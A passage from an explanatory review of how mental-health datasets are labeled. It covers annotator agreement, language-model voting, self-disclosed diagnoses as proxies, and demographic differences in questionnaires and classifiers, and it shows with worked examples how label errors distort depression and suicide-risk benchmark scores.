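Psychiatrists who apply a clinical scale to posts run into a similar problem. *Characterization of time-variant and time-invariant assessment of suicidality* (Gaur, Aribandi and colleagues, 2021) describes a user who wrote that they had once battled suicidal tendencies that had since gone away. The post counts as suicidal ideation under the C-SSRS, though the user was supporting someone else. The team therefore added a "supportive" category to the scale, and another for people who use at-risk language without active symptoms.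 Four psychiatrists labeled 500 users with the extended scale. Their reported agreement was 0.79 between pairs and 0.69 for the whole group.

Agreement is often lower when annotators are not clinicians or when they label individual symptoms. In *DepreSym* (2023), an annotator with a background in psychology and two computer scientists judged whether sentences were evidence of each of 21 depressive symptoms. Alpha was 0.32 on the first three symptoms and 0.60 across all 21. *Learning from various labeling strategies for suicide-related messages on social media* (2017) had five crowd workers label each of 2,000 tweets, and all five agreed on only 415 of them (21%). In an earlier project with a similar method, five workers agreed on 65% of tweets about jobs.

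*Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) presents a dataset of 516 SuicideWatch posts that one psychiatrist, Kim, sorted into four levels of severity. Two colleagues from the same hospital department relabeled only 20 of them. Agreement on those 20 was near perfect by weighted kappa (0.94 to 0.96 between pairs of annotators), which counts a disagreement of one level a ninth as much as a disagreement of three. Each pair disagreed on two or three posts, always by one level. Krishnan and colleagues describe this as evidence that other clinicians can follow the written definitions, and say that it does not establish the reliability of the other 496 labels.

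### What wrong labels do to a model's score

Suppose a test contains posts by 1,000 people, of whom 300 are depressed. The annotators label the people with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, so they identify 240 of the depressed people and wrongly label 35 of the others as depressed. A model reads the same posts with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95%, and its mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'.

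| | Labeled depressed | Labeled not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Actually depressed | 240 | 60 |
| Actually not depressed | 35 | 665 |
| Total | 275 | 725 |
| Model agrees with the label | 228 + 1.75 = 229.75 | 3 + 631.75 = 634.75 |
| Apparent score | 84% sensitivity | 88% specificity |

Among the 275 people labeled depressed, the model flags 95% of the 240 who are depressed and 5% of the 35 who are not, so it appears to catch 229.75 of 275, or 84%. Among the 725 people labeled not depressed, it agrees with the label for 5% of the 60 who are depressed and 95% of the 665 who are not, which gives an apparent specificity of 88%. Across all 1,000 people, the model's apparent accuracy is 86%, although its true accuracy is 95%.

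The distortion grows when the condition is rare. With the same annotators and the same model, but only 30 depressed people in 1,000, the annotators would correctly label 24 people as depressed and wrongly label about 48 others. The model's apparent sensitivity would drop to 35%.

Now suppose that a second model is only as accurate as the annotators, with a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 95%, and tends to make the same mistakes. In the original group of 1,000, it misses 60 depressed people, including 48 of the 60 whom the annotators missed. It wrongly flags 35 people, including 28 of the 35 whom the annotators wrongly labeled. It therefore agrees with 256 of the 275 positive labels and 706 of the 725 negative ones, for an apparent sensitivity of 93% and an apparent specificity of 97%. Its apparent accuracy is 96%, while its true accuracy is 90.5%. The benchmark would score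 it ten points higher than the better model.

A model can pick up annotators' mistakes by training on their labels, as DistilBERT did with PRIMATE, or by following their instructions. Kim, who labeled the posts for Krishnan and colleagues, had earlier written the definitions of the four levels and the prompt that explained them to the language models. Models with this prompt reached an F1 of 0.56, averaged over the four levels, compared with 0.40 for the best commercial moderation system. The prompt may have helped the models recognize how severe the risk was, or it may have taught them where Kim, a psychiatrist, sets the boundaries between levels. Labels from a psychiatrist who had not written the prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

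### Labels from a vote of language models

Some developers now use language models to label data. CRADLE Bench includes training data labeled this way. *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 17 models to sort 11,189 conversations from Chinese group chats into six categories of suicide risk. It accepted a label if at least two-thirds of the weighted vote supported it. It kept the 7,148 conversations that met this threshold and excluded the other 36% from training and evaluation. Agreement among the 17 models, measured by kappa, was 0.42.

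The case for voting depends on whether the models err independently. If each of 17 models labels 80% of posts correctly on a yes-or-no question, and they err independently, the majority will be right about 99.7% of the time. If they all mislabel the same posts, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, and the wrong labels will look certain because every model agrees on them.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. Two models that both guessed wrong at random would choose the same answer a third of the time, but the models tested did so substantially more often. Agreement was higher among models from the same company and among more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared mistakes can weaken a majority vote.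 A vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. Among the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong answer.

Neither study concerns mental health, where the amount of overlap may differ. But Wang and colleagues also found that related models tended to vote alike. They take the above-chance agreement between unrelated models as support for the labels, though these models could also agree because they learned the same misreading from similar training text. Scores against these labels are also hard to interpret when the tested model is related to the voters, since it may share their mistakes and score higher as a result, as in the example above.

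### Random error, systematic error and reasonable disagreement

Annotators make random errors when they are tired or hurried, or when a post is so close to the boundary between two labels that they might label it differently on another day. Having the same person label the same post twice can reveal such errors. *Comparing structured versus unstructured suicide risk assessment* cites an experiment with written cases in which psychotherapists' agreement with their own earlier ratings was only moderate, and psychology students' was low. Random errors tend to cancel out when several people label each post. Any that remain usually lower a good model's score, as in the first calculation.

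A systematic error is one that annotators share, such as mistaking inner tension for loss of interest. Adding annotators with the same training does not remove it. The design of a dataset can also introduce systematic error. *Leveraging Reddit for Suicidal Ideation Detection* describes a dataset in which two psychiatrists labeled 175 posts from SuicideWatch, while one of the researchers, in consultation with them, labeled 610 posts from other forums. Any difference between the psychiatrists' standards and the researcher's would look like a difference between suicidal posts and ordinary ones.

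Clinicians can also disagree without either of them being mistaken. Suppose a woman writes that she attempted suicide last year and is now coping. One psychiatrist rates her risk as high because past attempts matter, and another rates it as moderate because she has no current plan. In the experiment with written cases, agreement was worst for moderate risk, and K-Bench's clinicians likewise disagreed more about the severity of a risk than about its presence. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies, with reliabilities of only 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper attributes the disagreement to principled differences over what a good reply is. That may be right, but each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have rated the same reply differently a second time.

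If the disagreement is reasonable, there is no single correct label, and a model that gives the outvoted psychiatrist's answer loses marks for a defensible reading. Labels based on medical records have the same problem. In *Before the Labels*, Garg, Rao and colleagues (2026) audited a dataset of 12,759 hospital notes in which one annotator had marked evidence of suicide attempts and suicidal thoughts, and a physician had reviewed 2.6% of the notes. Where the notes left a patient's intent unclear, the annotator could choose "unsure". The accompanying software then merged "unsure" with "negative", so a clinician's doubt was recorded as a finding that the patient had not attempted suicide.

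### Adjudication, soft labels and evidence spans

One way researchers improve labels is adjudication, in which another person settles the cases on which annotators disagree. For *FigSIM* (2026), a dataset of memes about suicide, two annotators rated severity with a kappa of 0.65, and a third decided the disputed cases. Adjudication corrects some random errors, but the adjudicator never sees the posts on which both annotators made the same mistake. Where the disagreement was reasonable, the final label records only the adjudicator's preference.

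Some teams instead drop items that annotators disagree on, which can remove much of a dataset. *The methodology of Constructing the Large-Scale Dataset* (2026) compared labeling rules for a Russian collection of posts about suicide. Requiring unanimity kept 33% of the examples, compared with 71% for a simple majority. A test built from the unanimous examples would contain few borderline cases, so models would probably score higher on it than on the posts people write.

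Soft labels record how much annotators disagree. If three of five annotators see signs of depression in a post, its label is 0.6, and a model scores well if it gives a probability close to that. This avoids penalizing a model for being uncertain when the annotators were divided. However, a label of 0.6 could mean that the post is ambiguous or that two annotators were careless, and a mistake that all five share still produces a label of 1.0.

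Evidence spans, the words an annotator highlights to justify a label, let other people check that label. Garg and colleagues used them to show that 28% of the passages marked as current suicidal thoughts contained wording about the past. But highlighting is a weak check when annotators have already chosen the label. In the dataset used in *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (2026), annotators chose a risk level and then marked the words that supported it. All 1,024 posts above the lowest level have highlighted evidence, and 588 of the 611 posts at the lowest level have none. If a model finds the same evidence as the annotators in these posts, that mostly shows that it chose the same risk level.

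All three methods help annotators read a text more accurately, but even an accurate reading may not reveal the writer's condition. Suppose 100 people write that they can't sleep and see no point in their jobs, and a diagnostic interview would find that 60 of them are depressed. If annotators label all 100 posts as depressed, 40 of the labels are wrong, even though the annotators understood every post. The ideal soft label would be 0.6, but it can't be derived from the annotators' votes, because five careful readers might all see depression in the post, or none of them might. Only interviews with some of the writers would show how many were depressed.

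## Self-disclosed diagnoses and forum membership as substitutes for assessment

Many researchers skip annotation and label people by what they say about themselves or where they post. A user who writes "I was diagnosed with depression" counts as depressed, and so may anyone who starts a thread in a depression forum. These labels are proxies for a clinical assessment, and they are easy to collect. The scoping review *Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data* found platform-based proxies in about 76.5% of studies and labels from clinical or service records in 4.4%.

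A disclosed diagnosis has an advantage over an annotator's reading because it adds information from outside the text, namely the writer's report that a clinician once assessed them. However, a dataset built from these disclosures contains only people who share their diagnosis in public.

### From a search pattern to a classifier

Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues (2018) built *SMHD*, one of the largest datasets of self-disclosed diagnoses, from Reddit posts written between 2006 and 2017. They first searched for phrases such as "I was officially diagnosed with" and for names of nine conditions, including slang and common misspellings. They put a user in the depression group if a term for depression appeared within 40 characters of a diagnosis phrase.

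A manual check then found that 18 of 500 posts matching a diagnosis phrase were not genuine reports (in one, the writer was unsure of having been diagnosed), so the patterns were right 96.4% of the time. In a second check of 100 posts per condition, an average of 95.8% reported a diagnosis of the condition that the pattern had assigned. These percentages measure how often matched users claimed a diagnosis. Nobody checked whether a clinician had made it, whether it was correct or whether the person was still ill.

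Cohan and colleagues then dropped users with fewer than 50 posts on subjects other than mental health, which left 36,948. They chose controls from users with at least 50 posts who had never posted in a mental health forum or used a mental health term such as "depressed". Each control had to share a forum with its matched discloser and have between half and twice as many posts. The main dataset contains the 20,406 disclosers with at least nine such controls, and 335,952 controls. Before training classifiers to tell the groups apart, the team deleted all posts about mental health so that the classifiers could not identify disclosers from the disclosure itself.

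Each of these steps excludes some people. To match a pattern, a person must have received a diagnosis from a clinician and mentioned it publicly in wording that the pattern covers. *Negative affect variability differs between anxiety and depression on social media*, which relied on similar statements on Twitter, acknowledges that its sample includes only people who could obtain a diagnosis and share it online. The minimum of 50 posts removes people who write little, perhaps including some whose depression has made them withdraw.

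Cohan and colleagues adopted the rule for controls because disclosers used mental health terms more often than other users in almost every forum, even one about politics. The rule excludes depressed people who talk about their depression, but it includes those who never mention it and labels them healthy. A classifier trained on these labels scores better if it classifies these people as healthy.

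Forum membership is weaker evidence of depression than a self-disclosed diagnosis. *Mental Health Pandemic during the COVID-19 Outbreak* (2022) trained a classifier on 42,614 posts from Reddit's largest depression forum and as many from r/NoStupidQuestions, a forum for questions on any subject. It labeled the first set "depression-related" and the second unrelated to depression. These labels reasonably describe the posts' topics, but they would be wrong about some of the writers, such as a mother who asks the depression forum how to help her son, or a depressed man who asks the other forum how airlines set their prices. A classifier can separate the two forums by subject without detecting whether any writer is depressed.

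### A test on people with a clinical diagnosis

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested proxy labels against clinical diagnoses. The condition was schizophrenia rather than depression, so the numbers don't carry over directly, but the labeling methods are the same. The team trained three classifiers on Twitter users selected by three kinds of proxy:

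- Affiliation: 861 followers of an account run by a support organization for people with schizophrenia and their caregivers.
- Self-report: 412 people who had tweeted that they had schizophrenia.
- Checked self-report: 153 people whose statements two psychiatrists judged genuine after reading the disclosure and the ten posts before and after it. The psychiatrists agreed well on which were genuine and which were not (kappa 0.81).

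The controls for these classifiers came from a random sample of Twitter users. Ernala and colleagues excluded anyone who had mentioned schizophrenia and matched the rest to the proxy groups on language, number of posts, number of followers and number of accounts followed.

For comparison, they recruited 88 patients aged 15 to 35 from psychiatric departments and 55 healthy people whom earlier studies had screened for psychiatric disorders. The patients' diagnoses were based on a clinical examination that included the SCID. All participants donated their Facebook or Twitter archives. They trained a fourth classifier on data from 68 of the patients and 46 of the healthy people, then tested all four classifiers on the remaining 20 patients and 9 healthy people.

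| Training labels | AUC against the same kind of label | AUC on the clinical test set | Patients identified | Healthy people correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 of 20 | 4 of 9 |
| Self-report | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 of 20 | 2 of 9 |
| Checked self-report | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 of 20 | 1 of 9 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 of 20 | 8 of 9 |

The affiliation classifier had the highest AUC when tested on its own type of label and the lowest when tested on patients. Having psychiatrists check the labels helped somewhat, but the classifier trained on those labels still classified eight of the nine healthy people as having schizophrenia. Labeling all 29 people as patients would have been right for 20 of them (69%), while the three proxy classifiers were right for 21%, 48% and 55%.

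An AUC of 0.20 is far below chance and means that the affiliation classifier usually ranked healthy people above patients. It gave the patient the higher score in only about 36 of the test set's 20 × 9 = 180 possible pairs of one patient and one healthy person. Reversing its scores would produce an AUC of 0.80, so it had apparently detected a real difference between the two groups but associated it with the wrong group, an error that could not have been found without data from patients.

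The words the classifier relied on suggest how this happened. "Mental health", "illness", "stigma" and "thanks" all raised its estimate that a user had schizophrenia. The patients seldom used these words, which are typical of people who campaign, give support or share resources. The followers of a support organization include relatives, clinicians and charities. The classifier also labeled one healthy participant as a patient after he or she joked about being mentally ill, and it missed a patient who swore a lot because it treated swearing as evidence of health. The classifier trained on checked self-reports missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies.

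The test set had only 20 patients and 9 healthy people, so all of these figures are imprecise. A classifier that guessed at random would have an AUC between about 0.27 and 0.73 in 95% of such tests. The AUCs of 0.38 and 0.51 are therefore compatible with guessing, and the order of those two classifiers could be due to chance. The AUCs of 0.20 and 0.82 fall outside that range.

A difference in platforms is harder to dismiss. The proxy classifiers were trained on Twitter posts, while 99% of the posts by patients and healthy participants came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues compared the two platforms' vocabulary and concluded that the text was equivalent, with a similarity of 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for healthy participants (1 is identical). But a similar measure also gave 0.98 for the self-report users and the patients, and the self-report classifier still failed on the patients, so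 high similarity on such measures evidently does not guarantee that a classifier will transfer.

The patient classifier also had advantages beyond better labels. It was trained and tested on people from the same recruitment effort, with the same mix of platforms. That mix differed between patients and healthy participants, with 73 of the 88 patients but only 32 of the 55 healthy participants giving Facebook data. Across the whole sample, a rule that called every Facebook user a patient would have an AUC of about 0.62 without using any text. Most patients also had private accounts, whereas the proxy users posted publicly. The study shows convincingly that a high score against proxy labels is no evidence of a high score on patients, but it can't show how much of the drop was due to the labels.

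### Moving between datasets

Classifiers can perform much worse on a new platform even when the training and test labels are both proxies. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) trained depression classifiers on data from one platform and tested them on data from another. They found a substantial loss of performance, along with several confounding factors that could lead researchers to overestimate how well their classifiers work. A change of platform may also account for part of the drop that Ernala and colleagues observed.

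Classifiers also transfer poorly between datasets from a single platform. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022) compares three Reddit datasets whose designers defined depressed users differently. In two, the depressed users are people who reported a diagnosis, but only one of these datasets excludes posts from mental health forums. The third takes its depressed users from the members of a depression forum and its controls from r/AskReddit, a general discussion forum. A classifier that has learned the subject matter of a depression forum will have little of it to detect when those posts are missing. Poor transfer between such datasets shows that "depressed" can mean different things in datasets that look interchangeable, though it doesn't show which label is worse.

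### Diagnoses that go out of date

A label based on disclosure usually covers a person's whole posting history, including any years when they were well. *RSDD-Time* (2018) addressed this by annotating 598 self-reported depression diagnoses for how recent each was and whether the condition was still current.

In *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) returned to a widely used 2015 Twitter dataset to see what became of disclosers over several years. The dataset contained 477 people whose statements of a depression diagnosis experts had confirmed as authentic, and 872 controls randomly sampled from Twitter users with a similar mix of estimated ages and genders. Harrigian and Dredze collected tweets up to 2021 and could match 444 of the disclosers to their accounts but only 172 of the controls, for reasons that are not fully understood.

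One of the two researchers, a doctoral student in computer science, then used mainly the DSM-5 criteria to judge whether the tweets showed evidence of depression. The student read up to 30 tweets per person for each three-year period, choosing those that had most raised a classifier's estimate that the person was depressed. Separately, the team trained a classifier on each period and measured how well it distinguished disclosers from controls.

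| Period | Disclosers with at least some evidence | Disclosers with strong evidence | Controls with at least some evidence | Controls with strong evidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 164 of 215 (76%) | 136 (63%) | 15 of 83 (18%) | 3 (4%) | 0.71 |
| 2015–2018 | 49 of 107 (46%) | 28 (26%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 2 (4%) | 0.66 |
| 2018–2021 | 31 of 79 (39%) | 16 (20%) | 5 of 40 (13%) | 0 | 0.68 |

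Evidence of depression among disclosers fell by about half, but the AUC fell only from 0.71 to 0.68. A classifier trained on the first period scored 0.69 on the last. If the disclosers who no longer showed evidence of depression had become indistinguishable from controls, the AUC's margin above chance should have shrunk roughly in proportion, from 0.21 to 0.21 × 39/76 = 0.11, giving an AUC of about 0.61 in the last period.

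The reader may have missed depression that was there. Thirty tweets are a small sample, and some signs of depression in language, such as more frequent use of "I" and "me", are hard for people to notice. The judgments were also unreliable. When two other people relabeled a subsample, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.44.

Harrigian and Dredze were more concerned that the classifier had learned lasting traits of people who disclose. The disclosers' tweets were full of anger, loneliness and quarrels with other users, which suggests neuroticism, a stable tendency toward negative emotion. The disclosers also tended to write about sex, family conflict and drugs, which most people avoid discussing in public. Someone comfortable with those subjects is probably more willing to announce a diagnosis, and may remain so after recovering. Detecting depression then becomes, in the paper's words, "essentially,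 a topic-classification task". In a preliminary look at the data, the team had also found that fans of the singers Harry Styles and Demi Lovato were unusually common among the disclosers, and daily horoscopes among the controls. They used keyword filters to limit such effects.

Neuroticism often accompanies depression, so a classifier that detects neuroticism has some use, but it would flag an irritable person who has never been depressed and miss a depressed person with an even temper. Harrigian and Dredze therefore distinguish between identifying people who have a condition and identifying those who also disclose it.

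### Depressed people in the control group

In the first period, 3 of the 83 random controls showed strong evidence of depression, and 15 showed at least some. Three people are too few for a precise estimate, and neither count includes depressed people who never write about it.

Depressed people in the control group distort results most when controls outnumber disclosers. In a test with 100 disclosers, all depressed, and 900 controls, of whom 4% (36) are also depressed, a classifier that flagged every depressed person and nobody else would flag 136 people. The test would count 36 of them as false positives, so the classifier's measured precision would be 74% instead of 100%. Cohan and colleagues' strict rule would exclude controls who name their condition, so the depressed people left in the control group would be those who say least about it.

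Harrigian and Dredze recommend choosing controls by propensity score, the estimated probability that a person belongs to the disclosure group given traits such as age, interests and posting habits. Researchers would then compare each discloser with a control who seemed equally likely to disclose. The method can balance only traits that researchers can measure or infer, and willingness to talk about an illness may not be one of them. Harrigian and Dredze also recommend recording when each diagnosis was made, noting any other psychiatric diagnoses, and searching the data for misleading clues such as the fan accounts.

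### Evidence in favor of disclosure labels

Harrigian and Dredze's study also supports using self-disclosed diagnoses. Around the time of disclosure, three-quarters of the disclosers showed evidence of depression that fits clinical criteria, compared with 18% of controls, and only 10 of the 215 seemed to be in remission. Many of the signs persisted in later years. Harrigian and Dredze also point out that they studied a single dataset from one platform, and that others may be more or less noisy.

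The survey in *I Haven't Been Diagnosed, but I Should Be* supports the same conclusion. It compared what people wrote about their mental health with the severity of their symptoms, and found that those who said they struggled with depression, anxiety or insomnia generally did. The paper also notes that people who disclose online may differ from people who answer a survey. So when someone has recently and sincerely reported a diagnosis, the label is probably right more often than not. We can therefore learn more from disclosures about the people in a dataset than about depressed people outside it.

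### Who remains after the filters

Filtering for clean disclosures can leave a small and unusual group. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible*, wanted to trace how people write before and after they disclose a diagnosis on Reddit. They searched for posts from 2024 and then narrowed the results step by step:

| Requirement | People remaining |
|---|---|
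| A first-person disclosure phrase and a mental health term in a post | 83,140 |
| At least 20 posts, one of them with a diagnosis phrase and a named condition | 10,088 |
| An explicit claim to have the condition | 3,784 |
| One of the eight most common conditions, and at least five earlier posts | 1,881 |
| Only one of the eight conditions named, with no uncertainty about it | 865 |
| A disclosure post that meets all the criteria | 739 |

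Only 63 of the final 739 people had disclosed depression, while 389 had disclosed attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The early losses are not a concern in themselves, since many of the first 83,140 people were probably not reporting a diagnosis of their own. The fifth requirement is more of a concern because it removed 977 people, 52% of those who had met the first four, for mentioning more than one of the eight conditions. Depressed patients often have other disorders, so a group with only one diagnosis each is not typical of them.

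Even the people who remained wrote mostly about things other than distress. Ma and colleagues searched their other posts for phrases in five categories related to depression, such as low mood and self-criticism. Among people who disclosed depression, these phrases were most common in the month before the disclosure, when the average post matched 2.8% of the five categories, or 0.14 categories. At most 14% of posts, averaged across users, therefore contained any of the phrases. The true share of posts that express distress is probably higher, because the phrase lists caught only 37% of what human coders found in a validation sample. Phrases about self-harm were more common in the month after disclosure (6.3% of posts) than at any time in the year before it (at most 2.6%). Ma and colleagues warn against taking a lack of digital evidence to mean that someone isn't distressed.

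Datasets like these train and test models on recognizing people who disclose, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model recognizes anyone else. For example, a model might recognize 80 of 100 depressed users who have announced a diagnosis in public, but only 270 of 900 who have not and who give fewer signs. A test built from disclosures would put the model's sensitivity at 80%, but its sensitivity for all 1,000 users would be 35%. Collecting more disclosures would make the 80% estimate more precise but no closer to 35%. If the control group included some of the 900, the test would also count each one the model recognized as a false positive.

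People may tell a chatbot things they would never post, so public disclosure is also an uncertain guide to what appears in chatbot conversations. The woman in Chatterjee's article confided only in ChatGPT. If her public posts had been guarded and a researcher had picked her for a control group, the dataset would have listed her as healthy.

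## Differences between demographic groups

A model that recognizes depression well on average may recognize it badly in one group of people. The training data may include few members of that group, or people in the group may express depression in different words. The reference standard may also work differently for them, for example if a questionnaire asks about crying and depressed men rarely admit to it. Collecting more data can help if the group is underrepresented, but if the questionnaire is at fault, the new labels will contain the same errors.

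An overall score can hide differences between groups. Suppose a test includes 1,000 vulnerable users, 800 from one group and 200 from another, and a model recognizes 85% of the larger group and 55% of the smaller. It recognizes 680 + 110 = 790 people, so its overall sensitivity is 79%. The smaller group makes up 20% of the vulnerable users but 43% of those the model misses (90 of 210). If a new version recognized 90% of the larger group and only 45% of the smaller, overall sensitivity would rise to 81% even though the model recognized fewer people in the smaller group.

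Measuring the gap precisely takes a large test. With 100 vulnerable users instead of 1,000, the model would recognize 68 of 80 users in the larger group and 11 of 20 in the smaller one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in recognition rates would run from about 7 to 53 percentage points.

### Whether a questionnaire works the same way in every group

Measurement invariance means that people with the same true condition get the same expected score whatever group they belong to. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* (Galenkamp, Stronks and colleagues, 2017) tested for it in 23,182 adults in Amsterdam of Dutch, South-Asian Surinamese, African Surinamese, Ghanaian, Turkish and Moroccan origin. If the PHQ-9 is invariant, a Turkish and a Dutch participant who are equally depressed have the same chance of reporting tiredness on more than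 half the days.

The test starts from a statistical model in which one unobserved quantity, depression, influences the answers to all nine questions. Researchers fit this model to each group and then, step by step, force more of it to be the same in every group:

| Level | What the groups must share | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions go together | In one group, sleep, appetite and tiredness form a cluster separate from low mood |
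| Metric | How strongly each answer rises with depression | Poor concentration follows depression closely in one group and loosely in another |
| Strong, or scalar | How depressed people are when they move from one answer to the next | Equally depressed people report tiredness more readily in one group |
| Strict | How much each answer varies for reasons other than depression | Answers about restlessness are more erratic in one group |

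After each step, the researchers check how much worse the model fits the data. Galenkamp and colleagues measured fit with CFI, for which higher is better, and RMSEA, for which lower is better. A step failed if CFI fell by more than 0.01 or RMSEA rose by more than 0.015. The largest changes were a fall of 0.006 in CFI and a rise of 0.005 in RMSEA, so the PHQ-9 passed at every level.

A test of the whole questionnaire can overlook a fault in one question. Differential item functioning (DIF) means that equally depressed people from different groups tend to answer a particular question differently. Galenkamp and colleagues estimated each person's level of depression from all nine answers, then used that level to predict each answer. They tested whether ethnicity helped explain the prediction errors, either by the same amount at every level of depression (uniform DIF) or by an amount that depended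 on the level (non-uniform DIF). They counted a question as faulty if ethnicity explained at least 2% of the variation in the errors and the effect was statistically significant. No question met both criteria, and they conclude that the higher scores of some groups, such as people of Turkish origin, reflect more depression.

Other studies have had mixed results. *Depressive symptomatology in Brazil* reports that the Brazilian PHQ-9 met all four levels of measurement invariance for skin color, gender, age and education. In *Are comparisons of mental disorders between Chinese and German students possible?*, the PHQ-9 failed at the metric and scalar levels until the researchers let a few questions differ between the two countries, which is called partial invariance. *Measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire-9 depression scale* traced a difference between men and women to the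 question on sleep. *Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) notes that strict forms of invariance rarely hold for any survey scale.

On another depression scale, responses seem to depend on how the items are worded. *Psychometric Limitations of the Center for Epidemiologic Studies-Depression Scale* found that, among adults with HIV, White participants endorsed "sad" and "depressed" more readily than Black participants with the same overall level of symptoms. Black participants more readily endorsed feeling disliked. If people write as they answer questionnaires, a model that relies on words for sadness would miss depressed Black users more often than depressed White users. But differences on individual items don't always make the total score less accurate for one group. *Revisiting the Geriatric Depression Scale* found that three of ten items worked differently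 for people aged 75 and over, yet the scale's AUC was 0.83 for them and 0.84 for younger participants.

These tests estimate depression from the same answers whose fairness is in question. If one group understated all nine symptoms to the same degree, the questionnaire could therefore still pass, and the group's members would look less depressed. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, also objects that researchers seldom test the starting model strictly enough. In the Amsterdam study, two-factor models generally fit better than the single-factor model, which the team kept after adding three correlations between questions.

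Comparing the questionnaire with clinical interviews in each group would be a stronger check, but clinicians can be biased too. *Race-based biases in psychological distress and treatment judgments* found that members of the public expected mental illness to distress Black people less than White people. A small sample of mental health professionals showed a bias of similar size. If such clinicians label a dataset, a model that reproduces the bias will score well.

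### Groups missing from the training data

*Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) examined two Twitter datasets built from self-disclosed diagnoses. The smaller, CLPsych, had 475 people who disclosed a diagnosis and 475 controls, and the larger, Multitask, had 1,400 of each. Neither dataset recorded race, so the researchers inferred it from the words in people's tweets.

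The team estimated who should have been in the datasets by combining the makeup of Twitter's US users with national depression rates. White people and women were over-represented. Hispanic people were the most under-represented, and the training portion of CLPsych contained no Hispanic men. The estimate itself was uncertain because two national surveys disagreed about depression rates. One, which used the PHQ-9, found no difference between racial groups, while the other, which used DSM-5 criteria, found depression 1.25 times as common among White people as among minorities.

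Aguirre and colleagues then trained depression classifiers and measured their performance by group, combining Asian, Black and Hispanic users into "people of color" because there were so few of each. On CLPsych, F1 was 0.77 for White women, 0.41 for women of color and 0.76 for men of color. On Multitask, women of color had the highest F1 (0.91) and men of color the lowest (0.45). They conclude that the classifiers perform worse on people of color in general. Since the group with the lowest F1 differed between datasets, it is safer to conclude that performance was uneven and that a few unusual people could have influenced the figures for small groups.

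A shortage of data explained only part of the gap. When the team trained on equal numbers from each group, error rates were still higher for people of color than for White people. The usual signs of depression were also less reliable for people of color. Earlier research had found that depressed people use more first-person pronouns, but this was not true of people of color in CLPsych or of men of color in Multitask.

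### The same severity in different words

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, with participants who stated their own race. They recruited English speakers in the United States who completed the PHQ-9 and shared their Facebook status updates. From 2,121 people who had written at least 300 words, they selected 434 Black and 434 White participants, matched on age and gender. Three-quarters were women, and the average PHQ-9 score was 7.4. The two groups had written similar amounts, with medians of about 12,600 words for Black participants and 14,300 for White participants.

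White participants with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often. Black participants used these words more than White participants overall, but their use did not increase with the severity of depression. In the whole sample, 23 clusters of negative words were associated with depression, but five of them, including those about worthlessness and not belonging, were associated with it only among White participants.

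Rai and colleagues then trained one model on each group to predict PHQ-9 scores from text, using word counts, standard word categories and topics. They tested both models on people whose posts had not been part of the training data. They also repeated the experiment with numerical representations of text from BERT, an early language model. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores:

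| Features and training group | White participants | Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Words and topics, trained on White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Words and topics, trained on Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| BERT, trained on White participants | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| BERT, trained on Black participants | 0.16 | 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.39 means the predictions accounted for about 15% of the variation in PHQ-9 scores, and 0.13 means less than 2%. With 434 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap this large between the correlations. Training a model on Black participants' posts did not close the gap. That model appeared to do better on White participants than on Black participants (0.20 against 0.13), but chance could easily explain the difference.

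It is unclear why the posts revealed so little about Black participants' depression. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in their language, or may show in ways the study did not measure, such as tone of voice or speed of speech. The signs may also be present in the text but too varied for a model to learn from about 350 people, the number available for each round of training. The same number was enough for a model to learn some of the signs in White participants' posts.

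Another possibility is that people held back in public. Rai and colleagues cite evidence that depressed people express less negative emotion in communities where mental illness carries a stigma. If this explains the result, the gap might be smaller in private conversations with a chatbot.

The PHQ-9 might work less well for Black participants, but Rai and colleagues consider this unlikely because two earlier studies found it invariant across racial groups. Random error in the questionnaire is also a poor explanation for the lower correlation, because correlations fall with the square root of reliability. To lower the correlation from 0.39 to 0.13, the PHQ-9 would have to be about (0.13 / 0.39)² = 0.11 times as reliable for Black participants. A systematic difference, such as one group understating its symptoms, is harder to exclude without interviews.

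Rai and colleagues matched participants only on age and gender, so differences in income, education or region could contribute to their results. This weakens their claim that the matched design rules out other variables as explanations. A stronger study would interview the participants, match them on more characteristics, and compare their private messages with their public posts.

### Language models and a user's stated identity

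Large language models learn from far more text than these classifiers, which might help them with groups that depression datasets leave out. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) compared GPT-4o-mini with Mental-RoBERTa, a much smaller model adapted to mental health text. The task was to identify depression from interview transcripts in the DAIC-WOZ dataset, with an eight-item version of the PHQ-9 as the reference standard. Mental-RoBERTa's sensitivity was 71% for White participants, 46% for African American participants and zero for Hispanic participants.

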